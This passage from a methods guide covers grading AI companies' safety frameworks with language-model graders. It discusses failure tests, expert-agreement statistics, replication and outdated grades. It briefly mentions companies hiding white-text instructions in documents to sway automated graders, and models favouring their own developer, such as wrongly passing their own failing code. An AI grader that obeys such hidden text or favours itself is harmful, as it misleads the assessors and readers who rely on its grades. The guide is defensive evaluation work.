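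Cost is rarely a reason to skip these checks. At RAND's price per essay, five runs of three models on 780 pairs would cost about $47. Policy passages can be longer than essays, and newer models can be more expensive, but the time people spend reviewing the disagreements will usually cost more than running the models.

### Failure modes and how to test for them

Before the full study, the assessor should test for each of the following failures, using pairs that people have already graded.

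| Failure | Test |
|---|---|
| Leniency | Delete the sentence that earned a "met" and grade again. The grade should fall. |
| Too few or too many middle grades | Compare how often the model and the human coders give each grade. |
| Sensitivity to wording and order | Reword the instructions, shuffle the passages and reverse the list of grades. Count the changed grades beyond those that plain repeats produce. |
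| Evidence missed in long documents | Move the decisive passage to the start, middle and end. The grade should stay the same. |
| Recall of a company's reputation | Swap the company names on two ambiguous passages. The grades should stay with the passages. |
| Favour towards the model's own developer | Compare its grades for that company with those of models from other developers. |
| Text written to please automated graders | Add confident sentences that promise nothing. The grade should not rise. |
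| Silent model updates | Grade the same 50 pairs at the start, during and at the end of the study. |

Leniency and misuse of the middle grade can occur together. In the essay study, the models marked strong essays too low and weak ones too high, so their marks bunched in the middle. On a three-grade scale, a model like that would grade clear failures as "partly met". Another model might hardly use "partly met" and instead grade half-kept promises as successes or breaches. Average scores can hide both problems, so the test compares the totals for each grade.

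The test for long documents should use a real passage from the same company. An invented sentence about an unrelated subject stands out, so a model may find it easily but still miss an ordinary sentence in a footnote. If the grade depends on where the passage is, the assessor should give the model shorter extracts. The human search for evidence then becomes more important.

A company's reputation can bias its grades because the model's training data can include press coverage of the company and even earlier safety indexes. Another test for this is to send the model the codebook entry and the company's name without any passages. The only acceptable answer is "no evidence found", because any other grade must have come from outside the folder. A model could pass this test and still let reputation influence its grade when a passage is ambiguous, so the name swap is needed too.

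Companies could tailor their documents to automated graders. They could hide instructions in a document, for example in white text on a white page. A person can catch this by comparing the text that the software extracts with the page as readers see it. Legitimate polishing is harder to deal with. If models reward length and complex sentences in policy documents as they did in essays, a company could raise its grades without promising anything more. One person who tried PASTA said they might simply remove a passage that the tool flagged, which would improve the score without changing the system.

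Providers sometimes update a model silently, as DeepSeek did with "deepseek-chat". If an update changes 5% of grades, an assessor who regrades a set of 50 pairs will see at least one change 92% of the time. The assessor has to compare the number of changes with the number seen when an unchanged model repeats the grading, because a model whose grades vary between runs will produce false alarms. The assessor can avoid the problem by using a model whose weights can be downloaded and kept, if such a model grades well enough.

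### Favour towards a model's own developer

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build leading models and are also among the companies that assessors grade most often. There is strong evidence that models favour their own work, even when the criteria are precise. Pombal and colleagues had 12 models judge computer code against tests whose results a program could verify. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts, but it was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass failing code when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. A grader can therefore be accurate overall and still make its few mistakes in its own favour. On medical conversations, though, two Llama models graded their own answers more harshly than those of other models.

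Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that greater capability did not reduce the bias, and sometimes made it worse, in a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues.

Hiding who wrote each answer doesn't stop models from favouring their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own answers to medical questions more favourably than other models ranked the same answers, and revealing who wrote each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%. Models favoured answers from other models in their family by about the same amount. Labels showing who wrote an answer may still matter in other settings, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that they can bias a judge in either direction.

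All these studies concern text that models wrote. A company's staff may have written its safety framework with or without help from the company's model. No published test appears to have measured whether models favour their developers' policies. Such favouritism is plausible enough to check for, but the figures above should not be used to correct a company's score.

A check for whether a model favours its own developer has to separate favour from quality, because the developer's framework may simply be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which simple comparisons mixed the two. The assessor can separate them by comparing different graders on the same documents. Suppose a model gives its own developer 62 points and a panel of other developers' models gives that developer 55. For all other companies, the model's average is 48 and the panel's is 46. The model is 7 points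 more generous to its developer and 2 points more generous to everyone else, which leaves 5 points of possible favour. With 30 indicators, 5 points is only one and a half full grades, so the assessor should repeat the comparison with several models before drawing a conclusion.

Leaving each company's own model out of the panel that grades it can distort the ranking. Suppose two equally good companies, X and Y, each make one of three graders, and X's model gives both companies 60 points while the other two models give both 50. Without its own model, X averages 50. Y averages 55 because X's model stays on its panel. It is better to use the same panel for every company and choose models from developers outside the study. If those models are not good enough graders, the assessor can use the full panel for every company, including the companies' own models, and publish how each company's score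 changes when its own model is left out.

### Dividing the work between people and models

A model can be the second coder, grading every pair independently of the human coder. An adjudicator then resolves their disagreements, as with two human coders. This is a large improvement on a single coder, but agreement between a person and a model does not show that a second person would agree. The assessor should therefore report human-model agreement separately from intercoder reliability. A second person should also grade a random sample of pairs and every "not met" that could become a public accusation.

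Or the model can grade first and people can review its grades. This saves the most time, especially when a study has thousands of pairs, but it provides the weakest check, because reviewers see the model's grade and reasons before forming their own view. Reviewing only the pairs the model marks as doubtful is weaker still, since it misses the model's confident mistakes.

The third option is for people to grade first and the model to check their work. The assessor reopens a pair when the model gives a different grade or finds a passage that the coder did not cite. The coders still grade independently, and the model does the tedious work of rechecking. This option works best for catching slips and missed evidence. In Cecil and Freedman's study, for example, experts confirmed most of the errors that a model flagged.

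Dev and colleagues recommend using models to replace or support non-expert graders in large evaluations. The essay study's report recommends that people decide every final mark and use AI only as a "second pair of eyes", for example to flag essays where its mark is far from the examiner's. For compliance grades that name companies, leaving the final decision to people is safer, because the errors in PASTA and the essay study were largest at the extremes, where a grade is most likely to be read as praise or accusation.

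Any of these arrangements can fail if people defer to the model. Yang and colleagues warn that users may rely too much on automated compliance checks. The 12 people who tried PASTA, most of whom had little legal expertise, reported strong confidence that they could identify specific policy problems from its output, although the tool understated severe violations. A fluent explanation with a genuine quotation is easy to accept, particularly late in a long list.

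Reviewers, like adjudicators, should therefore write down a grade before they see the model's. If that takes too long, the assessor can measure how much reviewers defer to the model by planting wrong grades among its outputs, each with a plausible reason, and counting how many the reviewers correct. Suppose they correct 12 out of 20, and the model's own grades are wrong for 15% of 780 pairs, or 117. If those errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, reviewers will miss about 47 of them. The assessor must remove the planted grades before calculating any scores.

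## Testing language-model graders against experts

A careful set-up makes a model's grades easy to check, but the assessor still needs to know how often those grades match an expert's. Published tests give a rough idea, but none used the assessor's own codebook and evidence, so the assessor also has to run their own test. They can then use the results to correct the model's totals.

### Ten models and six legal experts

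The published test closest to compliance grading is *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models on 120 excerpts of technical documentation, the file a company prepares to show that its AI system complies with the EU AI Act. Companies publish almost none of these files, so GPT-4.1 mini wrote the excerpts in three steps. It first described fictional systems for eight high-risk uses, such as exam proctoring, credit scoring and emergency dispatch. Next it planned how each system might breach one of five articles of the Act, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Finally it wrote an excerpt that followed the plan without stating the breach openly. For a third of the excerpts, the instructions steered it towards compliance instead.

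Six people with legal training, from students to qualified lawyers, attended a session on the Act before scoring. Each excerpt went to three of them, who scored the probability that the system complied from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Their alpha was 0.651, just below the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires even for tentative conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one who scored well below the others and one who scored well above them. Without them, alpha rises to 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept the two experts' scores because dropping people after seeing the results would make the experts look more consistent than they were.

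The models received the same excerpts, the text of the relevant article and nearly the same instructions. The table compares each model's scores with the median of the three experts' scores.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score as the median | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
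| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 41.7% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 40.0% | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the median on all but seven excerpts. Several other models were lenient, o3 mini most of all. Kappa alone does not show whether a model is too lenient or too strict. Grok 3 mini and o3 have almost the same kappa, but Grok 3 mini would miss breaches, while o3 would report breaches where the experts thought the company had probably complied.

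Telling a lenient model to be strict is a poor remedy, because it can lower the scores without making them more accurate. When Marino and colleagues asked GPT-4o to be critical and "harsh but fair", its average excess over the experts fell from 0.46 points to 0.13, but its agreement with them also fell, from a kappa of 0.775 to 0.722. Removing the text of the articles lowered kappa more, to 0.654, which is a good reason to include the full codebook entry in every request.

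GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini agreed with each other much more closely (0.92) than either did with the experts. Both scored 42.5% of the excerpts too high. An assessor who used one to check the other would have found little to correct.

### Why 0.863 and 0.651 are not comparable

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.863 and the experts' 0.651 are different coefficients and measure agreement with different things, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model agreed with the experts better than they agreed with one another. The experts' alpha measures agreement among individual experts, while the model's kappa measures its agreement with their median, which removes much of the noise from individual slips and habits. If two experts give an excerpt 4 and the third gives it 1, the median is 4, so a model that answers 4 matches it perfectly despite differing from one expert by three points.

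To estimate how much using the median raises agreement, suppose each expert's score is the correct score plus a random error, the errors are independent and equally large for all experts, and individual experts agree at 0.651. A fourth expert of the same quality would then agree with the median of the first three at about 0.72, which is a fairer comparison for the language model's 0.863 than 0.651 is. Even a grader who was always right would reach only about 0.90, because the median still contains some error.

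The fairer figure depends heavily on the two outlying experts. Without them, individual experts agreed with each other at 0.786. At that level, a fourth expert would agree with the median at about 0.84, which would nearly eliminate the lead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.863. This comparison is rougher, because the model's figure comes from medians that include the outliers' scores. Still, the model could be well ahead of a typical panel member and only level with the more consistent ones.

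The median can also be wrong. Experts graded one credit-scoring excerpt 1, 5 and 5, so a model earned full marks for answering 5, even though the 1 meant that a legally trained expert thought a breach very likely. In a compliance study, an adjudicator should review such a case before anyone uses the median as the reference grade.

### What generated excerpts leave untested

The experts found the excerpts realistic, with a median plausibility score of 4 out of 5. But the excerpts are simpler than real evidence because each covers one system and one article, so the models did not have to find a decisive footnote in a long policy or reconcile two documents. The instructions to GPT-4.1 mini also ruled out breaches that consisted of lies or missing details in the documentation. Missing details are among the most common problems in grading AI companies, so AIReg-Bench provides little evidence about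 whether a model can tell "not met" from "no evidence found".

The fictional companies have no reputation that could influence a grade, no lawyers to soften promises with phrases like "where appropriate", and no reason to tailor their documents to an automated grader, though Marino and colleagues warn that real developers might. The five articles apply to high-risk systems such as hiring tools. The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models, which matter most for safety frameworks, are in another chapter.

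Agreement was probably also easier because the excerpts differed so much. GPT-4.1 mini wrote some to comply with the law and others to breach it, whereas the leading companies' frameworks are often similar. In the simple model above, halving the variance of the correct scores while keeping the errors the same would reduce the experts' agreement with one another from 0.651 to 0.48.

A model may know what an article of the law requires and still misjudge whether a company's document satisfies it, so tests on legal questions can't replace comparison with experts. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) lists a few benchmarks devoted to the Act, one of which consists of 100 multiple-choice questions. Zhu's study of framework revisions used real company documents, but its reference was one person's codes, which a model had helped produce.

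All ten models in AIReg-Bench date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones, including GPT-6 Astra, so the table is a poor guide to how well a current model would score. The methods of comparison and the kinds of error to look for don't depend on the model.

### Fluent documents and poor reasoning

A model grader did much worse in an experiment with a Polish legal exam. Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts, have to write a judgment on an invented case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models write judgments under exam conditions. The official examining committee marked them, and so did GPT-4o, which had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

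| Author of the judgment | Committee, out of 100 | GPT-4o, out of 100 | Committee, use of legal provisions, out of 30 | GPT-4o, use of legal provisions, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a Polish model) | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o scored all three judgments well above the pass mark of 50. Its highest and lowest scores were only five points apart, while the committee's were 29 apart. Nearly all of the gap between GPT-4o's scores and the committee's came from substance. On style and language, worth 10 points, GPT-4o gave at most five points more than the committee. The committee found irrelevant case law, misapplied articles and some articles that don't exist. It also noted that GPT-4.1's judgment looked like a real ruling until one read it carefully.

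GPT-4o was also lenient in AIReg-Bench, but there it still ranked the excerpts in roughly the same order as the experts. This may be because the grader in AIReg-Bench looks for a practice that conflicts with an article, while in the exam it has to notice that a well-written argument is logically flawed. Grading a safety framework can require either task. Checking whether a company names its outside tester is like the first, while judging whether its reasons for releasing a risky model are sound is like the second.

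Three judgments and one grader are too few to estimate how often this happens, and GPT-4o was already an old model when Karp and colleagues used it. The exam is still a warning about the choice of test material. An assessor who tests a model only on clear passages won't find out whether polished prose can lead it to grade wrongly, so the test set needs some well-written passages that experts have graded "not met".

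### How far experts differ from one another

To interpret how far a model's scores differ from an expert's, an assessor needs to know how far two experts' scores differ. Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026), at the Japan AI Safety Institute, report the difference between models and experts in *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, and readers can calculate the difference between experts from the paper's tables. They had five models compare a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute with nine other policy documents. Each model scored the agenda's similarity to each document from 0 to 5 on 15 topics, such as incident reporting and data quality. The models, all with publicly downloadable weights, were Mistral Large 3, Qwen3 Next 80B, Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron Nano 3 30B.

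Three AI safety researchers scored two of the nine comparisons, which gave 30 scores each. The models' scores differed from the researchers' by an average of 1 to 2 points, depending on the model and the researcher, while the researchers' scores differed from one another's by an average of 0.78 points. None of the models would therefore have been a good substitute for a fourth researcher.

The true gap may be larger, because the researchers worked from summaries and comparisons that a model had written. If a summary left out an important passage, the researchers couldn't take it into account. Using the same summaries probably also brought their scores closer together. But the models had only a brief label for each score, such as "partial overlap" or "limited overlap", and no detailed rules or examples. Semitsu and colleagues think this explains part of the gap. A codebook entry that supplied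 those rules and examples might narrow it.

Similarity also differs from compliance, so the study is more useful for finding which policies cover the same topics than for checking whether a company kept a promise.

### Stable scores that measure something else

A language model can give very similar scores on repeated runs even when those scores have almost no relation to what the assessor wants to know. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) studied 348 respondents to the European Commission's consultation before the AI Act, including companies, public bodies and campaign groups. Each had provided both a written submission and survey answers. Qwen3.5-397b read each submission five times and scored it from 0 to 5 on concern about safety, concern about rights and the importance of explaining AI decisions.

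The model's scores were almost identical across the five runs, with an intraclass correlation above 0.99 on every scale. But their correlation with the same respondents' survey answers was only 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explanations and 0.18 for rights. The wording of the questions partly explains these low correlations. The model scored whether a text mentioned safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the respondent was. Nearly everyone who mentioned safety was concerned about it to some degree, so the model's scores could not distinguish mild concern from strong concern.

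The gap also depended on who was writing. Business associations expressed much more concern in their submissions than in their survey answers, and public authorities expressed less. This kind of error does not average out across organisations. If a model grading safety frameworks responds to how much a company talks about safety, it will favour the companies that talk about it most, even if the assessor repeats the run many times.

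Batzdorfer and Santagiustina don't treat the survey as the truth, since people also distort their survey answers. They also didn't compare the model with human readers of the same texts, who might have done no better with the same question. In practice, the wording of the question matters. "Does the framework discuss outside testing?" and "Does the framework commit the company to outside testing?" can both produce perfectly stable grades, but only the second fits an indicator about commitments. Testing the model on passages that mention a measure without committing to it will show which question it is answering.

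What a grader's scores are compared with matters just as much. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) had six commercial models score five laws and policies, including SB 53, on five themes: antitrust, industrial policy, national security, civil rights and safety. They conclude that commercial models "flatten" a policy by scoring its main theme highly and neglecting the others. They compared the models' scores with those of another program, which measures how close a policy's passages are in meaning to a written description of each theme, and had no expert score the five documents.

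| Scores for SB 53, out of 100 | Safety | Antitrust |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program | 55.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.8 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.8 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 67.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 50.0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57.5 | 16.3 |

An antitrust score near zero is easier to defend than one of 48 for a law about safety frameworks and incident reports. Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that programs of this kind can compress scores into a narrow range, and that theirs can't tell whether a provision promotes something or restricts it. The flattening may therefore be in the reference scores rather than the models' scores, and only a comparison with expert scores could settle the question.

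The comparison among the six models is more informative. For each of the five documents, all six gave their highest score to the same theme. But their safety scores for SB 53 ranged from 50 to 79, given the same instructions and text. Current models can therefore agree on a document's main theme and still differ by almost 30 points on a score that an assessor might publish.

### When a model may replace a coder

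Once the assessor has chosen a model, at least three experts should independently grade a random sample of pairs from the study, and the model should grade the same pairs from the same folders. The assessor then leaves out one expert at a time and checks whether that expert or the model agrees better with the remaining experts. Comparing both with a consensus of all the experts would favour the expert, whose own grade helped to form it.

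Suppose experts A and B agree on 82% of pairs, A and C on 78%, and B and C on 74%. The model agrees with A on 80%, with B on 77% and with C on 72%.

| Expert left out | That expert's average agreement with the other two | The model's average agreement with the same two |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 74.5% |
| B | 78% | 76% |
| C | 76% | 78.5% |

In this sample, the model agrees with the other experts slightly more than C does, slightly less than B does and clearly less than A does. Averaging the three rows would hide these differences. The assessor should also find out why C agrees least with the others, because a careless expert is too easy for the model to outperform.

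The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025, turns this comparison into a statistical test. As Marino and colleagues applied it, the test leaves out one expert at a time, and the model wins an item if its score is closer to the remaining experts' scores than the left-out expert's score is. For example, the model wins if it gave 4, the left-out expert gave 2, and the other two experts gave 4 and 5. The test's main result is the share of experts the model could adequately replace.

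Marino and colleagues ran the test on 60 items with three experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed against all three experts, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed against two, and the other seven models passed against none. But nine of the ten models had a kappa above the experts' alpha of 0.651. Anyone who approved models by comparing kappa with alpha would have approved six that failed against every expert.

GPT-4o was one of the six. On average, its score was at least as good as the left-out expert's on 79% of items. That figure alone is not enough to show that it passed, because ties count as "at least as good" for both sides. When most items are ties, the expert's percentage can be even higher.

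The result also depends on the sample size and on how much worse than an expert the model may be. Suppose that on 60 pairs the model is closer to the other experts on 12, the left-out expert is closer on 9, and they tie on 39. The model leads by 3 pairs, or 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 7.6 points. At the usual one-sided 95% level, the data are still consistent with the model being 7 points worse than the expert. An assessor who tolerates a shortfall of 10 points would accept the model, but one who tolerates only 5 would not. With 240 pairs and the same proportions, the model would pass with either tolerance. As with the minimum agreement for human coders, the assessor should fix the tolerance before seeing any results.

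The test measures average performance across pairs, so if few companies break a promise outright, a model could miss most of the "not met" grades and still pass. The assessor should repeat the comparison for each grade and, where the sample is large enough, for each company. A pass applies only to the model version, codebook and kind of document tested, so a new model version needs a new test. As in the coders' pilot, the results should exclude pairs that the assessor used to improve the instructions.

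### Correcting a model's total with an expert sample

A model that is too lenient to replace a coder can still help to estimate a total. Suppose it grades 1,000 pairs and marks 50% of them "met". Experts then grade a random 100 of these pairs without seeing the model's grades. On 10 of them only the model says "met", and on 2 only the experts do. The model has therefore overcounted by 8 pairs in 100, and the corrected rate is:

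0.50 − (10 − 2)/100 = 0.42

The uncertainty comes from the sample of differences. Each pair scores +1 if only the model grades it "met", −1 if only the experts do and 0 if they agree. The mean difference is 0.08, and the variance is 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136. The standard error is √(0.1136/100), or about 3.4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 35% to 49%.

The assessor could ignore the model and use only the experts' 100 grades. If 42 of those were "met", the estimate would also be 42%, but its standard error would be √(0.42 × 0.58/100), or about 4.9 points. To reach 3.4 points without the model, the experts would have to grade about 214 pairs, so using the model's flawed grades saves them more than half of that work.

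The saving depends on how often the model and the experts disagree. If they disagreed on 24% of pairs, with as many errors in one direction as in the other, the corrected estimate would be no more precise than the experts' sample alone. The two coders in the White House study disagreed with each other at about that rate.

The correction works only if the sample is random. If experts grade only the pairs that the model marks as doubtful, they will find errors more often than they would in the other pairs, and the correction will be too large or too small. But the assessor can draw separate random samples from the pairs the model marked "met" and from the rest. In the example, the model is wrong on about 20% of its "met" grades and 4% of the others. Checking 67 pairs from the first group and 33 from the second, then weighting each group's result by the group's size, would reduce the standard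 error to about 3.0 points.

The corrected 42% estimates what these experts would have found if they had graded everything, so it includes any misreading they share.

Correcting the total does not correct individual grades. About 100 of the 500 pairs that the model marked "met" are probably wrong, and outside the sample nobody knows which ones. The model may also have graded two companies with polished documents too generously and the rest accurately. Subtracting 8 points from every company's score would not correct the ranking in that case, because the order would stay the same.

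To publish a ranking, the assessor would need a separate correction for each company. With ten companies and 100 pairs each, the random sample contains only about ten pairs per company, and a correction based on ten pairs has a standard error of almost 11 points. Few rankings of AI companies have gaps wide enough to be reliable with an error that large. Experts would therefore have to grade far more of each company's pairs, and the model would save them much less time.

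## Publishing an assessment so that others can repeat it

If an assessor publishes only final scores, readers cannot check the evidence, the rules or the grading. Another team can repeat the work only if the assessor also releases the materials used to produce the scores.

### What to release

| Material | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Saved documents, with versions and dates | Whether the coders read the right text, and whether the company has changed it since |
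| The codebook, with the date of every change | Whether the rules came before the grades, and which pairs needed regrading after a change |
| Each coder's original grade for every pair | How well the coders agreed, by any measure and for any company |
| The quotation and reason behind each grade | Whether the passage supports the grade |
| The adjudication log | Why grades changed, and whether one coder usually prevailed |
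| The weights and the script that calculates totals | The arithmetic, and whether the ranking survives different weights |
| For a language-model grader: version, settings, prompts and raw outputs | Whether the published grades match the outputs, and how many runs failed |

The raw outputs matter because nobody can run the prompts again if the developer withdraws the model. Where copyright prevents an assessor from republishing a document, the assessor can instead publish a link, the quoted passages and a hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so anyone who finds a copy elsewhere can use it to confirm that the copy is identical to the one the assessor used.

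Existing assessments release part of this list. Stelling and colleagues publish their weights and over 100,000 words of reasoning and suggested improvements, but the only scores they publish are those that came out of their internal review. Stanford CRFM (2025) publishes a report for each of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, explains what earns the point for naming the company's web crawler, ClaudeBot, and links to the document that names it. A reader can check that grade in a minute but can't see whether both scorers gave it at first. The index page lists the graded model as "Claude 4", which covers both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, so a new team would need a more exact label.

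### Should reviewers' grades stay confidential?

The Future of Life Institute releases its grading sheets and survey answers, so a new panel could grade the same evidence. It names its seven reviewers but publishes only their average grades.

This is reasonable because the field is small, and a reviewer who fails a company may later need its data or funding. A company that knows who gave it a low grade can also lobby that person before the next edition. But the average doesn't show how much the reviewers disagreed. Five reviewers who all give a company 2.0 produce the same C as five who give it 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.

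A compromise is to publish every grade under a random code. If each reviewer keeps the same code across domains, readers can spot a harsh grader, but they may also work out who it is from the domains graded, because reviewers grade only the domains they know. Giving reviewers new codes in each domain hides that pattern and still lets readers calculate agreement within the domain. If a domain has only two or three reviewers, the assessor should publish only how many there were and the typical spread of their grades.

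For a panel of named experts, the best default is probably to give each expert a new code in each domain. Coders on the assessor's own staff need less protection, and readers should be able to follow each one through the whole study.

### A replication in two stages

In a replication, a second team regrades a random sample using the codebook alone, before reading the published reasons. When its members are unsure what a rule means, they should write down the question rather than ask the first team, because every question marks a gap in the codebook.

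The second team may reach different grades because it reads the rules differently or because it finds different evidence. Repeating the assessment in two stages separates these causes. The new coders grade first from the original folders, then from folders that new searchers have assembled. The searchers know the cut-off date and which kinds of document count, but they must stay off the assessor's website, where they would find the original passages.

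A coder who grades the same pair in both stages will remember the first grade. With 200 pairs and two new coders, C and D, the team can avoid this by splitting the sample in half. Coder C grades pairs 1 to 100 from the original folders and then pairs 101 to 200 from the new ones. Coder D grades pairs 101 to 200 from the original folders and then pairs 1 to 100 from the new ones. Together they grade every pair from both sets of folders, neither sees a pair twice, and if one coder is stricter than the other, this affects the grades from both sets equally.

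Suppose that, of 200 pairs, the new grades match the published ones on 164 with the original folders and on 142 with the new folders. Differences in judgment then account for 18 percentage points of disagreement, and the new search adds 11. If 30 pairs match only with the original folder and 8 match only with the new one, the standard error of that 11-point difference is √((0.19 − 0.11²)/200), or about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval is about 5 to 17 points, so the new search almost certainly adds to the disagreement.

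The team should then look at each pair where the search changed the grade. If the first team missed a document that counts, the original assessor should correct the grade and look for similar documents from the other companies. If the two teams disagree about whether a document counts, the rule on admissible evidence needs rewriting. If a page has disappeared since the first search, neither team made a mistake, so the team should count that case separately.

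Comparing the new grades with the first team's shows whether that team relied on unwritten conventions. If its two coders agreed with each other on 85% of the sample but with the new coders on only 75%, even with the same folders, the first team's coders probably shared an understanding that isn't written in the codebook.

### What a falling average means

The average Transparency Index score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the fall does not measure disclosure alone, because the indicators also changed. The 2025 edition has nine unchanged indicators, 55 new ones, and 36 that Wan and colleagues derived by modifying, splitting or merging old ones.

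The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new in 2025 and averaged 21.5, while the other nine averaged about 49. Leaving out the newcomers removes about half of the 17-point fall. A fair comparison would also leave out the five of 2024's 14 companies that had dropped out, so that both years cover the same nine.

In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but in 2025 the team had to compile the reports for Anthropic and Mistral. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, the most of any returning company, and some of the drop may reflect its decision not to take part.

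Some disclosure did get worse. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Not every rule became stricter, however, and several indicators now require a company to disclose only its five largest data sources instead of all of them.

Regrading the 2024 documents with the 2025 codebook would show how much of the change in scores came from the grading rules and how much from changes in disclosure. The averages below are invented and cover the same companies in both years.

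| | 2024 codebook | 2025 codebook |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 documents | 60 | 50 |
| 2025 documents | 57 | 44 |

The published averages would be 60 and 44, a fall of 16 points. Under the new codebook, the 2024 documents score 50, so the change in rules accounts for 10 points of the fall and weaker disclosure for 6. If the 2025 documents are graded with the old codebook instead, disclosure accounts for 3 points and the change in rules for 13. Both splits are correct, and the assessor should publish both. They differ because disclosure fell more on the subjects that the new codebook emphasises.

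The same coders should grade both years' documents in mixed order. Otherwise, a team that has become stricter would mistake the change in its own grading for a change in the companies. Companies wrote their 2024 reports in answer to the old questions, so a missing answer to a new question may only mean that nobody asked. In that case, regrading those reports with the new indicators would make the old disclosure look worse than it was and hide part of the decline. The 36 derived indicators are less affected by this problem, so graders should report a separate result for them.

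The nine unchanged indicators are too few to settle the matter, because if scorers err as often as their disagreements imply, random mistakes could shift the average score of nine companies on these indicators by about 7 points between editions.

Comparisons between different assessments are weaker still. Wang and colleagues found no public information from 11 of 16 companies on how they protect model weights from theft. A year later, Wan and colleagues gave 8 of 13 companies credit for disclosing it. The questions and companies differed, and some companies published the information because it had been requested for the Index.

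### Fixed methods and changing panels

Stelling and colleagues say they keep their method fixed over time so that a change in score reflects a change in the framework. This makes score changes much easier to interpret, but coders may still start to apply the criteria differently. Each new edition should therefore include new grades for some old frameworks.

A fixed method also becomes outdated. Stelling and colleagues suggest that future work could align their criteria with the EU's Code of Practice. This would be useful to regulators, but new scores would no longer be directly comparable with earlier ones. An assessor can serve regulators and preserve the comparison by keeping the old criteria as a core score and reporting new ones separately.

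Of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 edition, 35 came from the previous edition. The other two, on safety incidents and military use, are new and are both in the Current Harms domain. Because reviewers choose their own weights within a domain, readers can't remove the new indicators and recalculate the grade. The trend in that domain is therefore less reliable than the trends in the other five.

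Robert Trager also joined the panel, which otherwise changed little. One new member can change a result as close as OpenAI's, which missed a C+ by 0.02. Nothing published suggests this happened, but the institute could rule it out by also calculating the trend from only the reviewers who graded the domain in both editions.

### When grades go out of date

Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which it calls "a comprehensive rewrite". Williams and Freund describe the changes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. Several of these changes affect subjects that Stelling and colleagues graded.

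| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Likely effect on an old grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing when safeguards are not ready | Anthropic implied that it would pause. | Anthropic removed this language. | Now too high |
| Security against theft by states | Anthropic committed to it for more capable models, with an escape clause. | Anthropic only recommends it for the whole industry. | Now too high |
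| Reporting overall risk | System cards covered tests and safeguards. | Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months. | Now too low |
| Outside review of procedures | Anthropic promised regular reviews. | Anthropic promises yearly reviews. | Probably still right |

The 34% that Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic can't be used as a grade for its current policy, which could score higher or lower. Williams and Freund think the new reports and safety goals partly make up for the lost commitments, but goals that the company calls non-binding may earn few points under a codebook that favors firm commitments.

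A new grade can also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July. Version 3.0 set its threshold for automated AI research at compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. By version 3.4, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would also cross it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists a revised threshold for biological and chemical weapons. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and published its assessment in July, the month version 3.4 took effect.

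Assessors can't regrade everything after each policy revision, but they can state beside every score which version of the policy they graded, and check for new versions on a fixed schedule. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons of successive versions, which make the affected indicators easy to find. Assessors can label those grades "out of date" until someone regrades them. SaferAI keeps online ratings, which the Future of Life Institute lists as last updated in July 2026.

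Grades for conduct last longer, because version 3.0 doesn't change whether Anthropic kept a promise while version 2.2 was in force. Only new evidence about what the company did would justify reopening such a grade.

### A model reporting statement

An assessor can put the main facts about reliability on one page. The assessment and all the companies below are invented.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
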